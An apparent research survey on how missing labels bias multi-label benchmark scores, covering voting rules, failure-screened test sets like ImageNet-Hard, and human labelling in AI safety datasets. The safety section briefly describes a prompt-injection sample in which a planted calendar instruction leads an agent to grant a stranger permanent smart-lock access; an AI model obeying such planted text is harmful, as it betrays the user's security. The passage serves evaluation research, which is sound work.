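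*r* = *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*) = 3*a*² − 2*a*³

where *a*³ covers all three finding it and the other term covers exactly two. Some projects instead accept every label that at least one annotator marked, a rule called the union. A correct label is then missing only if all three overlooked it, so *r* = 1 − (1 − *a*)³.

| Annotator recall | Reference recall, majority vote | Reference recall, union |
|---|---|---|
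| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

Majority voting helps when each annotator finds a label more than half the time, but below that rate it loses more correct labels than a single annotator would miss. Adding annotators doesn't solve this. At an annotator recall of 0.4, a majority vote among nine annotators would keep only 27% of the correct labels.

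If recall falls as the label count rises, majority voting makes the decline steeper. In the stopping model with *q* = 0.5, if each annotator comes across the labels in random order, annotator recall is 0.75 on items with two labels and 0.33 on items with six. A majority vote among three annotators raises recall to 0.84 on the two-label items and lowers it to 0.25 on the six-label items.

The formulas apply to each label separately, not to recall averaged across labels. If annotators always notice one label but notice another only 20% of the time, their average recall is 0.6, but the vote keeps 55% of the labels instead of the 65% that the formula gives for a recall of 0.6.

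### The price of accepting every label

The union recovers more correct labels, but it also keeps every label that an annotator added by mistake. Suppose six of the 30 labels on a list apply to an item, and each annotator wrongly marks each of the other 24 labels 5% of the time. The union then contains about 3.4 false labels per item, and the majority vote about 0.2. The last column below gives the F1 of the reference labels against the true labels, calculated from the expected counts.

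| Annotator recall | Rule | Correct labels kept (of 6) | False labels | F1 of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Majority vote | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | Union | 5.6 | 3.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | Majority vote | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | Union | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.67 |

Even at a recall of 0.4, majority vote gets fewer of the 30 yes-or-no decisions wrong than the union does (4.1 per item against 4.7), but it drops almost two thirds of the correct labels. A rule can therefore have the lowest error rate and still be a poor choice for a multi-label benchmark. This matters when reading statistical arguments for voting. For example, *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out how noisy annotators can be before majority vote stops achieving the lowest possible error in estimating labels.

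Other methods give more weight to reliable annotators instead of counting every vote equally. *MACE*, for example, estimates each annotator's competence and the true labels together. In an audio-tagging dataset, *What is the ground truth?* (2021) found that MACE kept more labels than majority vote in every category, even after the researchers removed the least confident 10% of its predictions. They concluded that a reliable minority is sometimes enough to justify a label. We can't tell from the count alone how many of the extra labels were correct.

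A method can also use the fact that some labels tend to occur together. In *Multi-Label Annotation Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, Wei, Zeng and Yin (2017) simulated annotators for several datasets, including one of music with six possible moods. One piece was truly "relaxing-calm", "quiet-still" and "sad-lonely". A model that estimated each label separately gave "quiet-still" a probability of 6% and so missed it, while a model that had learned which moods occur together gave it 99.6%. Across their experiments, Wei and colleagues report that the second kind of model improved on majority vote by 10% to 30%, but on treating the labels separately by only 1% to 6%, so most of the gain came from weighting the annotators.

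The simulated annotators were as likely to add a false label as to miss a true one, whereas the real annotators described so far mostly missed labels. A method like this can restore a missing label that usually accompanies the others, but when a transcript has an unusual combination of problems, the labels present provide little evidence of the missing one.

### When annotators miss the same labels

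*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes annotators are equally reliable and make independent errors. Errors were far from independent in *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of licensing-exam questions in traditional Chinese medicine. Three licensed practitioners answered each of 4,801 questions, and individual answers were right 62.5% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on 68.3% of the questions, but it was right on only 64.9%. All three practitioners were wrong on 616 questions, 2.4 times as many as expected with independent errors.

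Most of these questions had a single correct answer, so the errors were mainly wrong choices, not omissions, but they limit pooling in the same way. At least one practitioner was right on 87% of the questions, compared with the 95% expected if their errors were independent, so even the union of their answers recovers less than the formula predicts. In Luan and colleagues' transcripts, 8.3% of the final labels were missed by all three initial annotators, so no method of combining their answers could have recovered those labels.

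### A correct label that counts as an error

Suppose that a test set has *K* correct labels in total and that the reference contains a share *r* of them and no false labels. A model finds a share *ρ* of the correct labels, its true recall, and it also adds no false ones. Suppose too that the reference is as likely to contain a label the model found as one it missed. The score then follows in three steps:

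1. The model assigns *ρK* labels, of which *rρK* are in the reference. Its measured precision is *rρK* / *ρK* = *r*.
2. The reference contains *rK* labels, and the model found *rρK* of them. Its measured recall is *rρK* / *rK* = *ρ*.
3. Measured F1 is therefore 2*rρ* / (*r* + *ρ*), whereas the true F1 is 2*ρ* / (1 + *ρ*).

Missed labels lower measured precision but leave measured recall accurate. When annotator recall is 0.6, majority vote gives *r* = 0.65, so 35% of a flawless model's labels are counted as false positives.

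| True recall *ρ* | True F1 | Measured F1 when *r* = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The scores are too low and too close together, but the models stay in the right order. That order can change when models also produce false labels. If a model's true precision is *p*, its measured precision is *rp*, and F1 falls most for models that report many labels. Consider a cautious model with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.65, and a thorough one with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.90. The thorough model has the higher true F1, 0.79 against 0.77. Against a reference that lacks half of the correct labels, the cautious model scores higher, 0.55 against 0.50.

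In *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) describe the same bias in a more general setting and derive corrections for it. These corrections require an estimate of how many unlabelled cases are positive.

### How a perfect model can lose

In practice, annotators rarely miss labels at random. They are more likely to record obvious problems than subtle ones, and weak models are also more likely to find the obvious ones. For example, a transcript might have six correct labels, of which the reference contains three. The table compares a perfect model with two others that each find three of the six.

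| Labels the model names | True F1 | Measured F1 | Measured exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Only the three in the reference | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Only the three missing from the reference | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0 |

The perfect model has a precision of 3/6 and a recall of 3/3, for an F1 of 0.67. The second model, which repeats the annotators' omissions, scores 1.0 on all three. A developer choosing between them on these scores would pick the second, which misses half of the problems. The third model is as good as the second, but it scores zero because it found only the problems the annotators missed.

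A model that names two labels from the reference and one that the annotators missed also scores 0.67, so a tie requires much less than complete imitation of the annotators. If the reference lacks half of the correct labels, a model that finds only half of the correct labels scores higher than a perfect model when more than two thirds of the labels it finds are in the reference. If the model's omissions were independent of the annotators', on average half of the labels it finds would be in the reference.

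### Which scores suffer most

Exact match is the most fragile measure, because a single label missing from the reference makes a complete answer score zero. With *r* = 0.9 and independent omissions, a perfect model's expected score on items with six labels is at most 0.53. Evaluators might report that low score as a failure of models on complex items.

Per-label accuracy, by contrast, changes little when the reference is missing labels. If the reference for a list of 30 labels is missing two of the six correct ones, a perfect model's score falls by only about seven percentage points. On the 504-label image test set described earlier, losing half of the correct labels would lower the score by less than half a point.

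Missed labels can do harm even when only a small share of entries are wrong. In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data with just one correct label per image. Treating every other label as absent was right in almost all cases, but the few wrong "absent" labels could still significantly reduce the classifiers' performance.

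The averaging method also matters if annotators miss labels mainly on items that need many. Suppose half of the items have one correct label, which the reference always contains, and the other half have six, of which the reference contains three. A perfect model's measured precision is 0.75 if the evaluator averages it over items, but 0.57 if the evaluator pools all the model's labels, because six sevenths of those labels come from the items with six.

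Averaging by label instead shifts the penalty to the labels annotators tend to overlook. In Luan and colleagues' data, this was the label for repeated or stalled progress. If the project had stopped at three annotators, a model that was unusually good at spotting stalled agents would have scored poorly on precision for that label. This average weights all labels equally, so a few omissions on a rare label can move the overall score.

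### Human scores that come out too high

Benchmarks often report a human score next to the models' scores. If the annotators being scored also supplied the reference labels, the comparison favours them. For example, three independent annotators might each have a recall of 0.6 and add no false labels, with their majority vote as the reference. A label that one of them marked is in the reference if at least one of the other two also marked it, which happens 84% of the time. A correct label found by an equally thorough model is in the reference only 65% of the time, because two of the three annotators must have marked it.

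| | True F1 | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three annotators | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Independent model with the same recall | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The annotator leads by 19 points because their own vote helped decide the reference labels. Scoring each person against the others' labels removes that advantage, but people who skip the same kinds of labels would still agree with one another more than with a model that doesn't skip them.

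The bias can also favour the model, if annotators see its suggestions before they answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured how well language models applied a list of 20 labels to 200 quotes. For one label, about trust and relationships in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 was 0.28 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.82 against the labels of people who had reviewed GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the reference labels. Some of those labels could have been more accurate after the review, since a suggestion may remind people of a label they would have missed.

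Human scores are more trustworthy when the people being scored did not write the answer key. The key for TCMQA came from exam materials, so it gave no built-in advantage to the practitioners, who scored 64.9%. Huang, Lin and Lin tested 29 models, and nine beat the practitioners, the best by 22 percentage points.

### Models also name too few labels

The models under test can also give incomplete answers. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) assembled *SATA-BENCH*, a set of 1,604 "select all that apply" questions on subjects such as law, biomedicine and toxic language, with an average of 3.55 correct answers each. They told 27 language models that every question had at least two correct answers. Nearly all of the models still chose too few, and the best model selected exactly the right set of answers on 41.8% of the questions.

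Those models are now well out of date. TCMQA, from September 2026, includes 2,386 questions with several correct answers, 3.50 on average out of five options. It covers both old and newer models, but only small ones that people can run themselves. The table compares some results from the two benchmarks. "Count error" is the average number of answers chosen minus the number of correct ones.

| Benchmark | Who answered | Precision | Recall | Count error | Exact match |
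|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-BENCH | o3 | 87.5% | 81.2% | −0.39 | 41.8% |
| SATA-BENCH | GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 85.7% | −0.04 | 40.5% |
| SATA-BENCH | Llama 3.1 70B | 89.6% | 60.6% | −1.12 | 17.9% |
| SATA-BENCH | Crowd workers | 60.6% | 54.4% | −0.60 | 17.9% |
| TCMQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 92.4% | 90.4% | −0.10 | 55.0% |
| TCMQA | Qwen3.5-9B | 85.3% | 93.2% | +0.34 | 44.3% |
| TCMQA | Qwen3.5-2B | 81.3% | 42.2% | −1.66 | 4.9% |

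Language models commonly choose too few answers, but not all do. GPT-4.1 already chose about the right number in 2025, and Qwen3.5-9B chose too many. A model that chooses the right number can still fail exact match if one of its answers is wrong.

Xu and colleagues also report that models fell further short as the number of correct answers grew. They measured the shortfall as a difference in counts, which would grow even if recall stayed constant, so the result doesn't show that recall fell.

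Telling three of the models how many options were correct raised their average exact match from 33% to 54%. Asking them to examine each option in turn did not help, and they chose even fewer options than before. Separate yes/no questions were more effective at reducing omissions in seven smaller models. Recall rose in six of the seven, but precision fell in all of them. Survey researchers found a similar trade-off in people.

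### One label at a time

*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models produce several labels. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The researchers recorded these probabilities while versions of Llama 3 labelled emotions, moral themes and the contents of boxes. The larger and more heavily trained versions usually put nearly all of the probability on one label, wrote it, and then did the same for another. The second label was less accurate on average than the first.

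The probabilities did little to indicate when a model was about to stop adding labels. On one set of tweets, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next label given in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Models tended to give several labels more often when more of the examples in their prompts did. A prompt full of single-label examples can therefore lead a model to omit labels it would give with a different prompt.

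Decision models, a newer kind of system, have a related problem. They return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, and the probabilities add up to one. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, October 2026) tested three of them, Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asked whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older, and told the models to choose every passage that supported the answer. The two birth dates were in separate passages, so both passages were necessary. All three models gave Rubin's passage more than 90% and Sharapova's less than 10%.

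The probabilities must add up to one, so the total has to be divided among several correct options, but it doesn't have to be divided so unequally. Munot also gave the models five identical copies of a correct option, each of which should have received 20%. The average gap between the highest and lowest probabilities for these copies ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

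Across three datasets, the models ranked every correct option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of the lists with several correct answers. But when Munot selected all options above a cutoff, the best cutoff for each dataset recovered the exact set in only 34% to 64% of these lists. In many cases, the models ranked the correct options at the top but gave no usable indication of how many were correct. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option did worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

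### Whether models and people miss the same labels

The reversal in the six-label example occurs only when a model leaves out the same labels as the annotators, and a model can leave out just as many labels but different ones. There is little evidence that general-purpose models share people's omissions. In Gao and colleagues' project at Duolingo, where annotators gave their own answers before they saw the model's, the model sometimes found attributes that people had overlooked. Conversely, *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) reports that language models missed, on average, 80% of the 46 Bengali social media posts that people had labelled hateful and 75% of the 35 that they had labelled sarcastic. These samples are small, and the models chose one label for each question instead of any number from a list, but the results suggest that people and models can miss quite different things.

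In TCMQA, a larger comparison, Cohen's kappa between each model's errors and the practitioners' errors was between −0.02 and 0.02 for all 29 models, which is no better than chance. On the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, one of the strongest models scored 87%, about the same as on the rest. This lack of overlap beyond chance is surprising, because ambiguous questions should be hard for both models and practitioners, and the result needs repeating on other material. It also comes mostly from questions with one correct answer.

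Pairs of models did overlap in their errors, with kappas of 0.06 to 0.23. This matters if models help to produce the answer key. SATA-BENCH's label checkers saw answers from four language models, although they were told to try each question on their own first. Versions of all four later finished among the top eight in the ranking. These four models may simply have been the best available, but any omissions they passed on to the key would have improved their scores. The crowd workers had no part in making the key, so they had no such advantage.

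Training on incomplete labels creates the overlap directly. Tan and colleagues trained a model on the original DocRED labels. A rough estimate from their figures is that it found about 64% of the relations in those labels, but only about 15% of those that the re-annotation added. This estimate assumes that the old and new scores cover comparable documents. Some of the added relations were probably harder for anyone to find. Still, the gap is so large that the formula for independent omissions can't be right for this model, and the old labels made it look much better than it was.

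Benchmarks that re-annotate even a few hundred items could report each model's recall separately on the labels already in the reference and on those that only the second round found. If a model did equally well on both, its measured precision would be too low by the factor *r* and its measured recall would be about right. If it did much better on the old labels, its measured recall would be too high, and some of its lead over more thorough models could come from labels the annotators missed.

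## Label errors in test sets made of items that models fail

When models get almost everything on a benchmark right, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the items that chosen models get wrong. This rule is called a failure screen. A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its reference label is wrong. One photograph in ImageNet shows a sidewinder, but its label is "Saharan horned viper", the name of a snake that looks nearly identical. A model that recognises the sidewinder is marked wrong, so the screen keeps the image. A hard test set can therefore contain many label errors even if annotators are as accurate on hard items as on easy ones.

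In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. The label is wrong for 11.1% of the images in the whole set, and for 61% of the images that all 66 of the study's main classifiers get wrong.

### What counts as a wrong label

ImageNet gives each photograph one label from a list of 1,000 classes. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each class, then asked people whether each picture showed that class. Someone who is shown a feather boa and asked only whether it is a quill may well say yes, because "feather boa" is not offered as an alternative.

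Two groups have since relabelled the validation images. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, produced a set of labels called ReaL. They kept the original label for the images where six classifiers all agreed with it, about half of the total. For each of the rest, five people answered yes, no or maybe to up to eight classes that the classifiers had proposed. The researchers combined the answers using a method that estimates each person's error rate, because a simple majority vote recovered only 71.8% of the labels that experts had chosen for a sample of images. ReaL has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163.

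The newer relabeling is ReImageNet, from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators drew boxes around objects that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes, and they could consult model suggestions. The team first asked them to box every visible object, but the results depended on how long each annotator searched for tiny ones, so the final rules cover only objects that stand out at first sight.

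Guo uses ReImageNet as the main standard and ReaL as a check. Guo counts an original label as wrong if the annotators boxed no object of that class or of a duplicate class (ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", for example), or if they found no ImageNet class in the picture. Guo leaves out the 2% of images on which the annotators were unsure.

Guo counts the label "mouse" as correct for a photograph that shows a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. A model that answers "monitor" is marked wrong even though the photograph does show one, so the image can enter a test set made of items that models fail. About 30% of the validation images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so the 11.1% leaves out many images on which a right answer can be marked wrong.

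The two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images, but of the 9,858 labels that at least one of them marks as wrong, both mark only 3,008. The percentages therefore depend on which relabeling is used, but with either one, wrong labels are more common among the images that models fail. With ReaL as the standard, the share of wrong labels rises from 15.7% in the whole set to 69% among the images that all 66 classifiers fail.

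### How a screen concentrates errors

Guo expresses the share of wrong labels among the images that pass a screen as

*θ* = *πc* / *f*

where the terms, for the screen of 66 classifiers, are:

- *π*, the share of wrong labels before the screen: 5,410 of 48,912 images, or 11.1%.
- *c*, the share of the wrongly labelled images that pass: about 1,118 of 5,410, or 20.7%.
- *f*, the share of all images that pass: 1,833 of 48,912, or 3.7%.

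Of *N* images, *πcN* have a wrong label and pass, and *fN* pass in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives *θ*, which here is 1,118 / 1,833, or 61%. The share of wrong labels rises whenever *c* is larger than *f*.

This screen removed 79% of the wrongly labelled images, because at least one of the 66 classifiers gave each of them the same wrong label as the test set. But it also removed more than 98% of the correctly labelled images. The next table compares it with two milder screens, and the two middle columns are calculated from Guo's figures.

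| Images kept | Share of all images kept (*f*) | Share of wrongly labelled images kept (*c*) | Share of correctly labelled images kept | Wrong labels among the images kept (*θ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common classifier, ResNet-50, fails | 23.5% | 59% | 19% | 28% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 40% | 7% | 41% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.7% | 21% | 1.6% | 61% |

Each time a screen keeps half as many images, the share of them with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. A curve that Guo fitted to these screens predicted the results for two other families of models to within 2.4 percentage points on average. It was less accurate on new photographs. In ImageNet-V2, which was collected later using ImageNet's procedure, the curve predicted wrong labels on 46% of the images that all 66 classifiers fail, but the actual share is 67%.

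Of the 1,833 images, 26% have a correct label but show several objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of one object that none of the 66 classifiers recognises, which is what the builder of a hard test set is looking for.

An item that every model fails may still be labeled correctly. Meding (2021) found in *Trivial or impossible* that every model in the study misclassified the same 11.5% of the validation images, even apart from label errors. That is about three times the share that all of Guo's classifiers misclassified, so the share of images that look impossible depends on which models are tested.

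### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

For *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues collected images from ImageNet and similar datasets that the image-text model CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed and cropped versions. Because they knew this method would also select mislabeled images, they flagged 3,133 of the 13,630 images as doubtful, had students check them, and removed 2,280. They then removed another 370 from overlapping classes, which left 10,980 images, and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were still wrong.

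Just over half of these images come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look most of them up in ReImageNet. Of the 5,464 with a clear result, 32% have no correct label among the answers the benchmark accepts. That is about three times the rate in ImageNet, even after the clean-up. The rest, mostly sketches and photographs of household objects in odd positions, had not been relabeled in this way, so Guo had one volunteer judge 200 of them without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 and found 41% of those labels wrong.

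ImageNet-A, by contrast, showed no measurable increase in label errors over ImageNet. According to *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), the dataset's builders downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and removed those that ResNet-50 classifiers got right or gave more than a 15% probability of belonging to the correct class. They kept 7,500 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes. Guo's volunteer judged 200 of these images and found a wrong label in 10% of the 140 clear cases (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), compared with 11.1% for ImageNet.

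Guo cites the short list of classes as a reason to be cautious about screens like this one. A classifier that can choose among only 200 classes disagrees with the label less often, whether the label is right or wrong, so fewer images pass but the share with wrong labels stays about the same. When Guo applied a similar rule to ImageNet's own images of those 200 classes, 2.3% passed, and 24% of those had a wrong label. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9% passed, and 28% of those had a wrong label.

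The short list can't be the whole explanation, however. Only 6.5% of the original labels in those 200 classes were wrong, so even the restricted screen nearly quadrupled the error rate. After the screen, people also picked out clear images of single objects for ImageNet-A, which probably removed many of the errors. The comparison with ImageNet is also loose, because ImageNet-A's images came from other sources and Guo had no figure for how many of their labels were wrong before the screen. The volunteer also found 60 of the 200 images unclear, so the error rate ranges from 7% if all of those labels are counted as correct to 37% if all are counted as wrong.

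### Why the best score rose by only one point

In ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half, 32% of the images have no correct answer, but correcting for this raised the best model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Guo rescored 103 models on the 4,767 images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found. The confidence interval for the best model's change runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points, so it may not have improved at all.

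The correction had two large effects that nearly cancelled out. The model had originally failed 35.7% of these images, and 26% of those failures became successes, a gain of about 9 points. But 13% of its original successes became failures, a loss of about 8 points. In those cases the model had given the same wrong label as the benchmark, so it had been marked correct.

Classifiers may learn to reproduce such labels, since ImageNet's makers labelled the training images by the same procedure. Beyer and colleagues found that models learn patterns in the original labels. Photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original one about 30% of the time, but two leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time. The best model in Guo's test matched the original label on 50.8% of the 697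 images in which ReImageNet's annotators had found no ImageNet class, though in some of these it may have recognised objects that the annotators missed.

A more lenient correction, which adds ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers but keeps the original label, gives a very different result. The best model gains 8.0 points, because its answers can only change from wrong to right. Rankings changed little under the strict correction, and no top-ten model moved by more than two places.

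### Physics questions

Failure can point to an error in the answer key in text benchmarks too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions written by experts. Physicists reviewed the 98 questions that the model failed on every attempt.

| Cause of the failure | Questions |
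|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 86 |
| Correct answer that the grading program rejected | 4 |
| Wrong answer from the model | 8 |

Faulty questions and answers therefore account for 88% of the failures, compared with 61% in Guo's strictest screen. The physics figure depends more on the reviewers' judgment. The reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI. When two of them reviewed the same question, they chose the same cause for only 60 of 84 questions, and a third review settled the rest.

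After Ansari and colleagues dropped the 86 faulty questions, the model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing these questions is enough to explain the rise. The model had answered about 96 of the original 202 questions correctly, and 96 of the remaining 116 would be 83%. The reviewers looked only at failures, so they could not find faulty questions on which the model had matched an incorrect reference answer. Guo's strict correction removed credit for such matches, which had accounted for about 8 points.

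Scores can still rise a lot when reviewers check every question, whatever the model answered. Physicists did this for CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The repairs corrected the answer key and also added missing assumptions to some questions. A model is also unlikely to match a wrong formula in the answer key by chance, whereas a classifier can learn ImageNet's mistakes from thousands of examples. The number of errors in an answer key is therefore a poor guide to how much scores will change after a correction.

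### From one label to several

Selecting items that models fail collects wrong labels whatever their cause, so none of these results shows that annotators made the errors by saving effort. A careful person could have mistaken the sidewinder for a viper or accepted "quill" for the feather boa, and no amount of effort would separate "laptop" from "notebook".

Selecting items that models fail also gathers items on which people disagree. Guo screened 50,000 questions from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about pictures with ten human answers to each question. Fewer than half of the ten people had given the official answer in 19% of the questions overall, and in 66% of the questions that six models all failed.

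Most of this evidence concerns tasks with one reference label per item, where the typical error is a false label. Guo didn't test multi-label tasks, where the typical error would be a missed label. The formula suggests that a screen based on exact match could concentrate incomplete answer keys in the same way. Suppose 20% of the items in a multi-label benchmark have an incomplete key and the other keys are correct. A model gives the full set of correct labels on 70% of both kinds of item, and it never leaves out exactly the same labels as the annotators. It then fails every item with an incomplete key (*c* = 1) and 30% of the others, so *f* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The share of items with incomplete keys rises from 20% in the full benchmark to 0.2 / 0.44, or 45%, among the failed items.

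If annotators miss labels mainly on items that need many, selecting the items that models fail would also raise the average number of labels per item in the test set. A model that misses the same labels as the annotators would match some of the incomplete answer keys, so selecting the items it fails would keep fewer of those keys.

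## Human labels in multi-label safety evaluations

In safety evaluations, human annotators mainly give an item several labels when they sort harmful prompts and responses into categories or record what went wrong in an agent transcript. Many harmful items fit more than one category. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine safety datasets using 15 harm categories. Of the 16,423 conversations with an unsafe label, 35% fell into two or more categories.

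In one of them, a user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone called Amy permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent does so. The correct labels are "agent safety", "cyberattack" and "non-violent unethical behavior". All three describe this one act, so an annotator who stops reading after it can still assign them all, unlike in the hotel transcript.

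Three language models from different companies labelled every conversation. Mo and colleagues accepted the models' labels for the 20,133 conversations where all three agreed on the verdict and on every category, and left the other 12,327 to human annotators. Like exact match, full agreement is harder to reach when a conversation needs several labels, so the annotators probably saw a disproportionate share of those conversations. But when all three models agreed on labels that left out a category, no annotator had the chance to add it.

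### Asking for the fewest categories

The largest source of those conversations was an Nvidia dataset presented in *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) and built to train guard models (classifiers that screen prompts and responses for harm). Annotators could choose several categories. For example, they chose both "guns/illegal weapons" and "criminal planning/confessions" when a user asked how to ship a bomb to a friend without getting caught.

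The instructions told annotators to select "the minimum set" of categories and avoid overlaps where they could, but also to assign three or four categories to a text that needed them. An annotator who selects only one category may therefore be following the instructions, and the finished labels don't show whether that person considered the others.

Selecting "other" on the form also took more work than selecting the listed hazards, because annotators then had to pick from a further list or describe the hazard in their own words, and explain the choice. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these answers into nine extra categories, such as malware and fraud, and found few examples of each. Those hazards may be uncommon in the prompts, or some annotators may have avoided "other" because of the extra work. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions tables, extra typing led people to report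 fewer errors.

The dataset's main human label is a majority vote on whether a conversation is safe. Three annotators can pick three different categories and still agree that a prompt is unsafe. For one set of statistics, Ghosh and colleagues gave each unsafe sample only the category chosen most often, breaking ties at random, which drops any secondary harms. For another, they counted a sample under every category that at least one annotator had chosen, which keeps secondary harms but also any mistakes.

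The guard model they trained on this data predicted harm categories with up to 94% accuracy on a lenient test, which counted a prediction as correct if it belonged to the same broad theme as the reference label. If the reference label was "violence", for example, "criminal planning" and "guns and illegal weapons" also counted. The model therefore usually recognised the general kind of harm, but a model that left out half of the applicable categories could score just as well.

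### One label where several apply

Other projects allow only one answer, as *ATBench* does for each of its three questions (the source of the risk, the agent's failure and the resulting harm). If several labels seem plausible, annotators choose the one most central to the main chain of events. For the hotel transcript, they would have to choose between deception, the privacy breach and the unsafe purchase.

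For a dataset called Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, reduced each failure to a single step. They collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents cooperate. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would have made the task succeed. If *C* is the set of all decisive mistakes in a log, the label is

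(*i*\*, *t*\*) = the pair in *C* with the smallest *t*

Suppose one agent skips a relevant web page at step 4, and another ignores a warning at step 9 that the answer is incomplete. If correcting either mistake would have made the task succeed, the label records only the mistake at step 4.

A single label per item is useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix first. A score on such labels measures how often a model makes the same choice as the project's annotators, but not how many of an item's problems it noticed, because the model is asked for only one problem and gets no credit for naming others.

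A model that recognises every problem can still lose points when the labels record only one. Suppose that Mo and colleagues had kept one category for each unsafe conversation, and that such a model had to name one without knowing which they had kept. If it chose at random among the categories that applied, it would be right on the 65% of conversations where only one category applied and on at most half of the rest, for a score no higher than 82%. On the hotel transcript, where three categories applied, it would have a one in three chance of being right.

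This may explain some of the low scores on *ATBench*. When the official failure label was that an agent had chosen a malicious tool, models often answered that it had acted without confirmation or with excessive privileges. The benchmark marks those answers wrong, but an agent that runs a malicious tool without asking arguably fits both labels. *ATBench* acknowledges that its format may miss valid secondary labels. But the format can't account for most of the gap between the models and the graduate students, because the best model matched the failure label on 16.5% of unsafe transcripts, while the students matched it on 67.3% of their sample under the same rule.

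These datasets can't test whether recall falls as the label count rises, because every unsafe transcript has exactly one reference label for each question. Under the rule in Who&When, an annotator who reads from the beginning and stops at the first decisive error gives the correct answer, even if more errors follow.

### ATBench's audit

A program generated ATBench's initial labels by sampling a risk source, a type of failure and a harm, and a language model then wrote a transcript to match. Five of the researchers audited all 1,000 transcripts. Two reviewed each one independently, and a third resolved disagreements.

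They changed only 5 of the safe/unsafe verdicts but made 165 corrections to the finer labels, so about a quarter of the unsafe transcripts (129 of 497) had at least one wrong label. The table compares the correction rate with how often the graduate students disagreed with the final labels on their sample of 50.

| Question | Labels changed in the audit | Share of unsafe transcripts | Students' disagreement with final labels |
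|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | 64 | 12.9% | 15.3% |
| How the agent failed | 67 | 13.5% | 32.7% |
| Resulting harm | 34 | 6.8% | 15.3% |

If the reviewers had rejected labels for the type of failure as often as the students disagreed with them, they would have changed about 160 instead of 67. But the students chose from the full list, whereas the reviewers saw an existing label and changed it only if the transcript didn't adequately support it. The reviewers could therefore keep a defensible label even if a fresh reader would have chosen a different one.

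The audit measures how often the software's labels lacked support, but it provides little evidence about how often people omit labels. The reviewers started with a form that was already filled in and had no space for a second type of failure, although a model writing a transcript meant to contain one failure can include others by accident.

### Hours of reading for one label

The three experts who annotated Who&When spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on its 184 logs, or about 27 minutes of work per log. They had to follow each agent's reasoning and sometimes visit the websites it had used, to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had failed to find it. Each expert marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain. They discussed these labels until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work.

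The experts may have been uncertain even when they had found every mistake. Zhang and colleagues explain that several agents often made mistakes in the same log, and that annotators had to decide which was the most serious, which could be subjective. The formal definition also requires a different task, choosing the earliest decisive mistake.

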